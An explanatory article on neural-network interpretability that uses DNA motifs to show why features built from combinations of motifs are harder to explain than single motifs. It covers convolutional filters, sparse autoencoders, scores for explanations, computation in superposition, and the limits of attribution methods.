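# Feature complexity and interpretability: why combinations of motifs can be harder to explain than single motifs in deep networks

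## What motifs, features and explanations are

A deep neural network uses a stack of layers to turn an input, such as an image, a sentence or a stretch of DNA, into a prediction. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones, called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights until the predictions fit the data, so people have to work out afterwards what the activations represent. This work is called interpretability, and much of it examines one feature at a time. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Some features depend on a single recurring pattern, called a motif. Others depend on several motifs, which may have to appear in a certain order or at a certain distance from each other. DNA is a good place to start examining whether these combination features are harder to explain, because biologists were cataloguing its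 motifs years before anyone trained a deep network on them.

### Motifs and the filters that scan for them

Transcription factors are proteins that control which genes are active by attaching to particular short stretches of DNA. The stretches that one factor attaches to are similar but not identical, and the pattern they share is the factor's motif. A DNA motif is roughly 6 to 20 letters long, written in the alphabet A, C, G and T. Biologists usually represent a motif as a position weight matrix. To build one, they line up many sites where the protein binds, count how often each letter appears at each position, and compare those frequencies with the frequencies in background DNA. The core collection of JASPAR, an open database of these motifs, contains 2,633 curated profiles, including 1,019 from vertebrates (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*).

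Scoring a stretch of DNA against a motif is a matter of addition. *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites* (2026) gives the usual formula for a window *w* of *L* letters:

$$\ell(M,w)=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log\frac{P_M(w_j\mid j)}{P_{\mathrm{bg}}(w_j)}$$

The numerator is the frequency of the window's *j*-th letter at position *j* of the motif, and the denominator is that letter's frequency in background DNA. If G fills the first position in 80% of the binding sites and makes up 25% of the background, a window that starts with G gains log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7. A letter with the same background frequency that fills the position in only 5% of sites lowers the score by about 2.3. A whole sequence's score is that of its highest-scoring window on either strand.

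Because the formula is a sum, each position counts separately. Ovek Baydar and colleagues list this as a well-known limit of such matrices, since neighbouring and even distant letters can affect binding jointly. The matrices also leave out context, such as other proteins nearby. The standard notation for a single motif therefore cannot express that a G counts only if there is a T at another position, let alone that one motif counts only if another is close.

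The first layer of a convolutional network computes nearly the same sum. The DNA enters as a grid with four columns, one per letter, in which each row has a single 1 and three 0s. A filter is a smaller grid of weights. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* gives the example of a filter with 9 rows and a sequence of 1,000 letters. The network multiplies the filter with the first nine letters, adds up the products, moves along by one letter and repeats, which yields 992 scores. At each position the 1 picks out one weight, so the result is a weight-matrix score. In its proof, *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) sets the filters to the weight matrices of the relevant motifs, so that the layer carries out exactly the standard motif scan. A network then typically sets low scores to zero and keeps only the highest score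 in each short window, a step called max-pooling. Further layers scan the remaining scores for patterns.

In an ordinary network, though, training sets the weights, and a filter need not end up representing a whole motif. In the network that *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings* examines, 160 of the 320 first-layer filters resemble a motif in JASPAR. Such a resemblance is fairly weak evidence that a filter has learned that motif. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) trained networks on artificial DNA containing motifs from a set of 12, so they knew which motifs were there to be learned. In one of these networks, about 45% of the filters matched a motif in JASPAR, but only about 13% matched a motif that was in the data.

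### Features with one part and with several

The simplest place to look for a feature is a neuron, which is a single number in a layer's activations. A feature can also be a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over many neurons. Its strength on a given input is the weighted sum of their activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as something whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses that concept. It treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

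The running example is an invented feature that responds to a DNA sequence only when the sequence contains both motif A and motif B, with at most ten letters between them. This feature is a conjunction (an AND) with motif syntax, meaning that the arrangement of the motifs matters as well as their presence. It is easy to confuse with three simpler features.

| The sequence contains | Single motif: A | Conjunction: A and B | Conjunction with syntax: A and B within ten letters | Polysemantic: A or B |
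|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A | responds | silent | silent | responds |
| only B | silent | silent | silent | responds |
| A and B, 50 letters apart | responds | responds | silent | responds |
| A and B, 5 letters apart | responds | responds | responds | responds |

All four features respond to the sequence in the bottom row, so no number of sequences of that kind can distinguish them. Only the row with the motifs 50 letters apart distinguishes the conjunction with syntax from the plain conjunction.

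Real transcription factors behave like the example fairly often. *DNA-guided transcription factor interactions extend human gene regulatory code* reports a laboratory screen of more than 58,000 pairs of transcription factors. The screen found 2,198 pairs that interact on DNA, and 1,329 of those prefer their two motifs at a particular spacing or orientation. It also found 1,131 composite motifs that differ markedly from the motifs of the separate factors, so the individual motifs are not always recognisable in the combination. The example's sharp limit of ten letters is a simplification. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* distinguishes hard syntax, with preferred distances near 7 and 11 letters between motif centres, from soft syntax, in which the joint effect fades gradually with distance until the motifs act independently beyond about 100 letters.

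A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, any one of which is enough to activate it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Although "A or B" is as long a description as "A and B", a neuron that responds to "A or B" can be split into separate features without losing anything, while splitting "A and B" loses the feature because it requires both patterns together.

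Polysemantic neurons are often explained by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which sharing lowers the loss even without that pressure. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the word correctly in A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.69.

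### Sparse autoencoders

Because neurons are often polysemantic, researchers look for better units. Their main tool for the past few years has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and closely studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

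It works in two steps. An encoder computes how strongly each latent is active on the activation vector *x*, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions to rebuild *x*:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+W_d f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the columns of *W_d* are the latents' directions, and the *b* terms are constants that training also sets. Finding 4,096 strengths from 512 numbers has no unique answer, so the training loss asks for an answer in which few latents are active:

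$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' strengths, multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.1, a reconstruction that has a squared error of 0.3 and uses two latents at strengths 2 and 1 has a total of 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. Adding a third latent at strength 1 would lower the total only if it reduced the squared error by more than 0.1.

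Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly than summing their strengths, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it. With the sum as the penalty, the autoencoder could lower it without using fewer latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. Even then, the penalty tends to push strengths below their proper values. A later variant, the top-*k* autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

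A latent, like a neuron, still needs an explanation, because neither term of the loss rewards it for matching one human concept. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that single latents in genomic models often represent part of a concept or several concepts merged together.

### Three ways to explain a feature

The oldest way to explain a feature is to list the inputs that activate it most. Researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by the feature's activation, and look for what the top inputs have in common. In the running example, these would be sequences in which A and B sit close together. A reader would have to notice both motifs and also the absence of wide gaps between them, which is harder to see than something present. The method is easy to run and requires no theory of the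 network, but the reader has to put the explanation into words.

Attribution scores each piece of a single input by how much it contributed to the response. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the response changes as each piece is changed slightly. Others, such as *in silico* mutagenesis, make full substitutions. This method replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with each of the other three in turn and records the output, which takes 600 runs for a 200-letter sequence. Biologists then pool the results over many sequences. For JASPAR, Ovek Baydar and colleagues computed attributions for 1,259 networks, used TF-MoDISco to cluster the high-scoring stretches, and obtained 353 motif patterns for 240 transcription factors. Attribution locates the parts of an input that matter, but different methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues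 note, and additive scores cannot express cooperation between motifs.

Because there are millions of latents to explain, researchers increasingly have a language model write the explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model with openly available weights, 40 snippets of text on which a latent was active, with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed. The model replied with a short description, such as one that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". At their prices, a million descriptions would cost about 200 dollars. The description depends a good deal on which snippets are chosen. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce a specific description that fits those examples but misses the rest of the feature's range, while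 using examples from the whole range sometimes produces one too broad to be useful. Each snippet was also just 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so none could contain a whole combination whose parts lie further apart than that. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

### Scoring an explanation

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a feature responds. Most scores start from four counts over a set of inputs. True positives (TP) are inputs where the description applies and the feature responds, and true negatives (TN) are inputs where neither happens. False positives (FP) are inputs where only the description applies, and false negatives (FN) are inputs where only the feature responds.

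In a hypothetical set of 100 DNA sequences, motif A occurs in 25, motif B in 25, and both in 10, where they are always within ten letters of each other. The table shows how the description "contains motif A" scores against the running example and the polysemantic feature.

| Score | Formula | Feature is "A and B within ten letters" | Feature is "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 10/10 = 1.00 | 25/40 = 0.63 |
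| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 10/25 = 0.40 | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 10/25 = 0.40 | 25/40 = 0.63 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 20/35 = 0.57 | 50/65 = 0.77 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 85/100 = 0.85 | 85/100 = 0.85 |

Leaving out one part of a conjunction makes a description too broad and lowers its precision, while leaving out one alternative of an OR makes it too narrow and lowers its recall. Either mistake barely changes accuracy, because most sequences contain neither motif and the description still classifies those correctly. Overlap and F1 avoid this problem by ignoring true negatives. They always rank descriptions in the same order, since F1 equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

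The choice of score therefore determines whether an evaluation detects that an explanation is missing a part. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that a very common check, asking people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest inputs, measures only recall. On that check, "contains motif A" would get a perfect score in the running example. They also tested 18 metrics by randomly removing correct labels from a concept or adding wrong ones, to see whether the score fell as it should. Only five passed: overlap, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

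Paulo and colleagues score written descriptions by detection accuracy. A second language model reads the description and a series of texts, and judges for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Detection accuracy is the share of correct judgements, and it depends heavily on which inactive texts are used. In the DNA example, with ten active and ten inactive sequences, the description "contains motif A" scores 1.0 if none of the inactive sequences contains A. It scores 0.5, the accuracy expected from random guessing, if all of them contain A without B.

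Some studies train a known rule into a model so that they can check explanations against it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) plants rules that decide yes or no from one to four of ten named fields, such as a car's colour or its price. An AI agent sees ten of the model's decisions, proposes a rule and then predicts the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of those predictions that match the model's decisions, so 72 right out of 90 gives 0.80. Field F1 applies the F1 formula to the fields instead of the inputs. If the planted rule uses three fields and the agent names two of them plus a wrong one, field F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Field F1 is more lenient than held-out accuracy because an agent can name every field and still have the rule wrong. A four-field rule in this design contains 15 decision points, each with its own threshold.

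### Does quality fall as parts are added?

Combinations of motifs should be harder to explain than single motifs because each extra motif multiplies the number of possible descriptions, even though it adds only a few words to each one. The 1,019 vertebrate profiles in JASPAR allow 1,019 explanations with one motif, about 519,000 with two and about 176 million with three, before considering order, spacing or orientation. The right explanation has to be identified from ten or forty examples.

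This argument shows that an explanation can be hard to find, however, not that it is hard to understand. "Motif A and motif B within ten letters of each other" is a short explanation that anyone who has it can check quickly. A method may fail to find it because it scores the motifs one at a time, because its examples never include A without B, or because its vocabulary includes motifs but not distance. A better method, better examples or a richer vocabulary would fix those failures, but none of these would help if the feature were inherently hard to explain.

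## How a network builds a feature from several parts

A conjunction of two motifs is cheap for a network to compute, since a single neuron can do it. Let *a* be 1 if motif A is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *b* do the same for motif B. The neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
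| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the −1, the neuron would respond to either motif alone, like the polysemantic "A or B". The AND and the OR have the same incoming weights and differ only in this constant, called the bias, so the weights alone don't show which one a neuron computes. A conjunction of more parts needs a lower bias, and for four motifs the neuron has to subtract 3.

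Real activations are not limited to 0 and 1, so the AND is soft. An unusually strong match to motif A can produce the same output as ordinary matches to both A and B. For example, if *a* reaches 2, the neuron outputs 1 even when motif B is absent.

### Order and spacing from a second layer

The AND neuron's output doesn't depend on where the motifs are. Koo and Eddy use a toy example to explain how a second convolutional layer can add information about position. The first layer has only two filters, one for GTG and one for CAC, and the network has to distinguish the patterns CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter. All three contain both GTG and CAC, so the network has to tell them apart by where the filters respond.

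Max-pooling keeps a rough record of where matches occur. Suppose each pooling window covers three letters and a match's position is that of its first letter. In CACGTG, GTG starts three letters after CAC, so it always falls one window later. In CACNNNGTG, it starts six letters after CAC, so it falls two windows later.

| Pattern | First window | Second window | Third window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | CAC | GTG | – |
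| GTGCAC | GTG | CAC | – |
| CACNNNGTG | CAC | – | GTG |

A second-layer filter that covers three windows can tell these rows apart. To detect CACGTG, the filter can have a weight of 1 for CAC in the first window, a weight of 1 for GTG in the second, zero weights for everything else, and a bias of −1. This is the same as the AND neuron, except that each input has a position. The filter outputs 1 on CACGTG. On the other two patterns, at most one part is in the right place, so it outputs 0. Two more filters of the same kind detect those patterns.

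The network records the position of each part only by the window it falls in. In CACNGTG, GTG starts four letters after CAC, which places it one window later for two of the three possible window alignments and two windows later for the third. When it falls one window later, the sequence can set off the filter for CACGTG. Koo and Eddy note this ambiguity and add that a network can get around it by learning more of each pattern in the first layer or by using extra filters.

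The problem is much worse with a pool size of 20. Both parts of CACGTG fall into the same window in 17 of the 20 possible alignments, and both parts of CACNNNGTG do so in 14 of 20. When this happens, the second layer receives the same input for all three patterns: one CAC and one GTG somewhere within 20 letters. It can still detect that both parts are present, but not their order or spacing.

### Equally accurate networks that are not equally readable

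Koo and Eddy used the toy example to predict what first-layer filters learn. Training changes the weights only as long as the network makes errors. If the second layer can assemble CAC and GTG into a whole motif, the errors disappear and training stops changing the first-layer filters while they still hold fragments. If wide pooling makes assembly impossible, the errors persist until the first-layer filters hold whole motifs.

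Koo and Eddy tested this on their artificial DNA, 25,000 sequences of 200 letters that each contained one to five of the 12 motifs. The networks had to predict which motifs each sequence contained. They all had 30 first-layer filters of 19 letters, 128 second-layer filters, and two pooling steps whose sizes multiplied to 100, so they differed only in the placement of the pooling. Koo and Eddy measured accuracy by AU-ROC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen sequence with the motif above a randomly chosen sequence without it (guessing gives 0.5).

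| First pool size | AU-ROC | Share of first-layer filters that match a true motif |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.955 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.961 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.880 |

The accuracies hardly differ, but the share of readable filters goes from almost none to almost all. Someone who looked at the first layer of the network with a pool size of 2 would conclude that the network had learned nothing about these motifs.

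Several controls support assembly as the explanation. Koo and Eddy built a network with 50-letter pooling windows that started every two letters, so it had as many windows as the network with a pool size of 2, but each window kept little information about position. About 89% of its filters matched true motifs. In another control, they kept the pool size at 2 but narrowed the second-layer filters to a single window, so they could not compare neighbouring positions. About 75% of that network's filters matched true motifs. The clearest result came from using three-letter filters. With a pool size of 2, the network reached an AU-ROC of 0.968 although none of its filters matched a true motif. With a pool size of 50, its AU-ROC fell to 0.648.

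The accurate but unreadable networks contain whole motifs one layer deeper. In the network without early pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters match a true motif, compared with 0.7% in the first layer. When Koo and Eddy inserted another convolutional layer and delayed the pooling until after it, whole motifs appeared mainly in the third layer. They could check this only because these networks do no pooling before the layer being examined. Pooling normally hides which letters activate a deeper filter, which is why genomics now has separate algorithms for decoding deep neurons.

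The pattern also holds on real binding data for the same 12 proteins. Going from no early pooling to a pool size of 25 raised the share of first-layer filters that match a relevant motif from 2% to 75%, while AU-ROC fell slightly, from 0.918 to 0.903. Koo and Eddy attribute the drop to the limited number of filters, since fragments can be recombined into many patterns, while a filter that matches a whole motif represents only that one. Giving the readable network 120 filters instead of 30 raised its AU-ROC to 0.920, so readable filters here seem to require a wider layer more than a sacrifice in accuracy.

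These results complicate any comparison between single motifs and combinations. A motif that biologists treat as one part can be a combination of fragments in the network, and the number of fragments depends on the pooling. Failing to find a motif in the first layer is not evidence that the motif is complicated, because another network with the same accuracy learns it in a single filter. Koo and Eddy point out that even a first layer full of recognisable motifs does not show how the network combines them.

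*ExplaiNN*, a later design for genomics, goes further toward readability. Each unit contains a single first-layer filter followed by a small network, and the output is a weighted sum of the units. It also replaces ReLU after the first layer with an exponential function, which improves the recovery of real motifs from the filters. But because the units are combined only by this sum, no unit can compute an AND of two filters. A conjunction would have to fit inside one 19-letter filter, so the parts are easier to read but the network loses much of its capacity to combine them.

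### Many conjunctions in the same neurons

So far each conjunction has had its own neuron, but covering every pair this way takes a number of neurons that grows with the square of the number of inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) describes an arrangement that needs fewer neurons and works when only a few inputs are active at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members. Any one of those neurons may have fired because of some other pair, but most of them will not have, so the average is close to right. Researchers call this computation in superposition, meaning that the layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

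*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes a more orderly version called feature channel coding. A channel is the set of neurons that a network uses to compute one AND. The paper's introductory example is a layer that computes three ANDs: *x*₃ with *x*₆, *x*₂ with *x*₄, and *x*₇ with *x*₉. In the layer's weight matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each input, columns 3 and 6 are identical. The rows where both columns have a 1 are the channel for *x*₃ AND *x*₆.

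Channels can overlap. Suppose, for example, that neurons 1, 2 and 3 form the channel for *x*₃ and *x*₆, and neurons 3, 4 and 5 form the channel for *x*₂ and *x*₄. Each neuron adds its inputs and subtracts 1. The next layer averages each channel and treats anything above ½ as true.

- If *x*₃ and *x*₆ are active, neurons 1, 2 and 3 each output 1. The averages are 1 for the correct AND and ⅓ for the other, so both answers are right.
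- If *x*₃ and *x*₂ are active, neither AND is true, but neuron 3 fires anyway because it receives both inputs. Both averages are ⅓, and both answers are still right.
- If *x*₃, *x*₆ and *x*₂ are all active, neuron 3 outputs 2. The average for *x*₂ and *x*₄ rises to ⅔, and the network wrongly treats that AND as true.

The stray contributions are called interference. Spreading a conjunction over several neurons dilutes the interference, and keeping few inputs active at once makes it rare. But neuron 3 would be hard to explain even when the network's answers are all correct, because its strongest inputs would be a mixture of unrelated pairs, even though each conjunction it helps compute has only two parts.

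Channels can make the conjunctions readable again without example inputs. Training does not produce exact 1s and 0s, so Adler, Alistarh and Shavit look at the signs of the weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, describe the pattern for an AND of four inputs: four positive weights into the neuron, a negative bias, and a positive weight out of it. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas by ordinary gradient descent and found such codes in them. Performance improved as the codes emerged during training. Reading the codes is easier in these networks, where every input is a named variable, than deep in a large network, where a layer's inputs are themselves features that somebody has to identify first.

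Kong and colleagues measured how crowding affects these codes. They trained networks to evaluate a formula that is true if any of eight clauses is true. Each clause is an AND of four inputs that no other clause uses. With eight neurons, test accuracy was 78.7%, and only four of the eight clauses had clear codes. They then split each neuron in two, dividing its inputs between the halves and keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. Dividing the inputs by clause raised accuracy to 99.4% and made all eight codes clear. Dividing them at random, which requires no knowledge of the clauses, raised accuracy to 88.7%. Their theory explains this gain. With four inputs per clause, doubling the neurons by random division should cut the expected number of collisions between clauses by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. The clauses were equally complex before and after the split, so the crowded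 network was hard to read because clauses shared neurons.

### How few neurons are enough

There is a limit to this sharing, which Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive by counting. Take a network with a fixed layout that can compute any ordered list of *m*′ pairwise ANDs if its parameters are set appropriately. Different lists need different parameters. The same *m*′ ANDs can stand in *m*′! different orders, so the parameters have to hold at least log₂(*m*′!) bits, which is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 ANDs and grows in proportion to *m*′ log *m*′. A layer that connects *n* neurons to *n* others has *n*² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, this gives

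$$n \ge c\,\sqrt{m'\log m'}$$

for some constant *c*. Turned round, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* conjunctions. A longer version of the proof covers networks that make mistakes on some inputs. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the ANDs without error using on the order of √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons, when only a few inputs are active at a time, so the limit is nearly tight.

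Storing which of *m*′ features are active takes on the order of log *m*′ neurons, far fewer than computing *m*′ ANDs. If the constants were all 1 and the logarithms base 2, a million features would need about 20 neurons to store, and a million ANDs would need at least 4,500 to compute. Real constants will differ, but because of this gap, the number of features a layer can hold is a poor guide to how many combinations it can compute.

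In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that the lower bound applies to a layout that has to be able to compute every possible list, and that a network with one particular job can be smaller. For example, the construction by Hänni and colleagues computes all pairs of *m* inputs with about *m*^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the bound for arbitrary lists of that length would require at least about *m*. This doesn't contradict the bound, because "all pairs" is a single fixed task and the weights need not record a choice of list. The logarithmic factors can be large, however. For the version of the construction in which each input has its own line into the layer, Shi and colleagues calculate that with a million inputs, which form about 500 billion pairs, the factor of log⁸ *m* alone is about 25 billion.

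### What training actually produces

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may find others. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks, typically with 1,000 neurons, on all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The networks solved the task without channels. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every input and contributed to every output.

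Newgas worked out how this dense circuit computes an AND. Each neuron's weights take only two values, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, with both weights high, both low, or one of each in either order. The next layer adds the two groups whose weights match, subtracts the two mixed groups and multiplies by 4. With a bias of 0.05, the result is exactly 1 if both inputs are active and exactly 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces. The networks kept this design even when they had enough neurons to give every pair its own. A search for a few neurons dedicated to a conjunction would find nothing, though the circuit has a compact description once understood.

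Other effects are also easy to mistake for computation in superposition. An earlier toy network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2026) traced the advantage to accidental mixing of the inputs in the training target and found that it disappeared without the mixing.

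Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then got a similar network to share neurons between inputs by changing how its errors were penalised. With the usual squared error and no mixing, the network still handled only half the inputs. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the inputs, they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. This is good evidence for shared computation in a trained network, but it doesn't yet demonstrate it for conjunctions, because each function involves just one input.

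For large language models, the evidence is indirect. Interference like that in the three-AND example would build up from layer to layer unless the model removed it, so a model that computes in superposition should damp disturbances that do not correspond to features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this damping in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed early activations in various directions and measured how far they had to push before later activations changed substantially. For directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", they had to push further along a mixture of two directions than along either one alone. They express this effect as an exponent, which is 2 if the model treats mixtures like any other direction. The exponent was about 2.3 for the contrast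 directions and about 2 for random ones. This is consistent with error correction around features, but it does not identify any particular conjunction that a model computes.

A probe, a simple classifier trained to read "A and B" from the activations, may succeed even if the model never uses that conjunction. Shi and colleagues cite a result from Hänni and colleagues that suitable random networks already make every pairwise AND readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. To show that a language model relies on a conjunction, researchers would need to intervene on the activations, as in the swap in the 50-neuron network, and measure a change in what the model does next.

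## Why importance scores and example lists miss combinations

The most direct way to test whether a motif matters to a network is to remove it from a sequence and run the network again. If the output falls, the motif mattered. But when the network responds to a combination of motifs, the size of the fall depends on which other motifs are in the sequence, and one score per motif can't record that.

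### AND and OR with the same scores

Suppose a feature outputs 1 on a sequence that contains motifs A and B. Let f(AB) be that output, f(A) the output when only A remains, f(B) the output when only B remains, and f(none) the output when neither does. The table compares a conjunction, an OR whose output never exceeds 1, and a feature that adds ½ for each motif.

| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
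| f(none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(A) and f(B), each | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| f(AB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion score of each motif | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Shapley value of each motif | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Second difference | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A motif's deletion score is the drop in output when it is removed. Under AND, removing either A or B takes the output from 1 to 0, so both score 1. Under OR, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0. Someone relying on these scores would conclude that neither motif matters, even though removing both takes the output to 0. The same thing happens when a sequence contains two copies of one motif and either copy is enough.

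Deletion scores also don't add up to the response. They total 2 under AND and 0 under OR, while the response is 1 in both cases. Shapley values, which come from game theory, fix the total. The calculation adds the motifs to the empty sequence one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each motif makes when it arrives. Two motifs can arrive in two orders, so the value for A is

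$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[f(A)-f(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(AB)-f(B)\big]$$

Under AND, A adds 1 only if it arrives second, and under OR, only if it arrives first. Averaged over the two orders, its value is ½ in both cases. The two motifs' values add up to 1, but they don't show whether the feature needs both motifs or only one.

Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, has the same problem. It raises the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way. For the AND neuron ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), the output stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises during the second half, so each input gets ½. For an OR computed as min(*a* + *b*, 1), the output rises during the first half and is flat afterwards, so each input again gets ½.

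The second difference does separate the three features:

$$I(AB)=f(AB)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\text{none})$$

The second difference is the part of the two motifs' joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR. Once the deletion scores are known, computing it takes only one more run, with both motifs removed. It equals the sum of the two deletion scores minus the effect of deleting both motifs, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for AND and 0 − 1 = −1 for OR.

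Scores for single parts can be misleading as well as ambiguous. Suppose a feature follows an XOR rule, responding when exactly one of two motifs is present but not when both are. On a sequence with both, each motif has a Shapley value of 0, because it raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* tested importance maps on artificial DNA with an XOR between the patterns GCTCAT and CGCTTG, in a data set with three planted patterns. On a positive sequence, the maps could highlight only whichever of the two patterns was present. On a negative sequence that contained all three patterns, every method gave the patterns either all positive or all negative scores, so the XOR was not visible in any of the maps.

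For a simple case in language, suppose a network rates "good" at +1, "not" at 0 and "not good" at −1. The Shapley value of "good" in "not good" is 0, because the word raises the rating by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 after "not". The second difference is −2. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) describes interactions as letting a model build hierarchical representations of its input, which makes them a natural place to look for linguistic structure.

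Another approach is to identify which motifs are necessary and which are sufficient for the model's prediction. When a sequence contains both motifs, each is necessary but not sufficient under an AND rule, and sufficient but not necessary under an OR rule. Bharti et al., in *Uncovering BioLOGICAL Motifs and Syntax via Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, base an explanation method on this distinction and use it to infer the logic between motifs. They also criticise methods that score each DNA letter in isolation, because motifs are contiguous stretches.

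### Interactions of higher order

The second difference extends to any number of parts. For a set *S* of *k* motifs, the interaction of order *k* is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T)$$

The sum runs over every subset *T* of the motifs, including the empty one, and the sign flips with each additional motif left out. For three motifs, this is f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(none). Mathematicians call the formula a Möbius transform, and game theorists call its result the Harsanyi dividend. Computing it for k motifs takes 2ᵏ runs of the network, which is 8 for three motifs, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty.

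These terms describe the feature completely, because f(*S*) equals f(none) plus the terms for all the nonempty subsets of *S*. A motif's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Under AND, A has a term of 0 and receives half of +1. Under OR, it has a term of 1 and receives half of −1. Sharing the interaction therefore gives A a Shapley value of ½ in both cases, which makes the two features look the same.

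An AND of *k* motifs has one nonzero interaction term, of order *k*, while an OR of *k* motifs has 2ᵏ − 1. For an OR of three motifs, each single term is +1, each pair is −1 and the triple is +1, so the terms add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 when all three motifs are present. Yet the two rules are equally long when stated in words. If the terms described which motifs are absent instead of which are present, the three-motif OR would need only one term besides the constant, and the AND would need all seven. The length of an explanation in interaction terms therefore depends partly on how the terms are defined.

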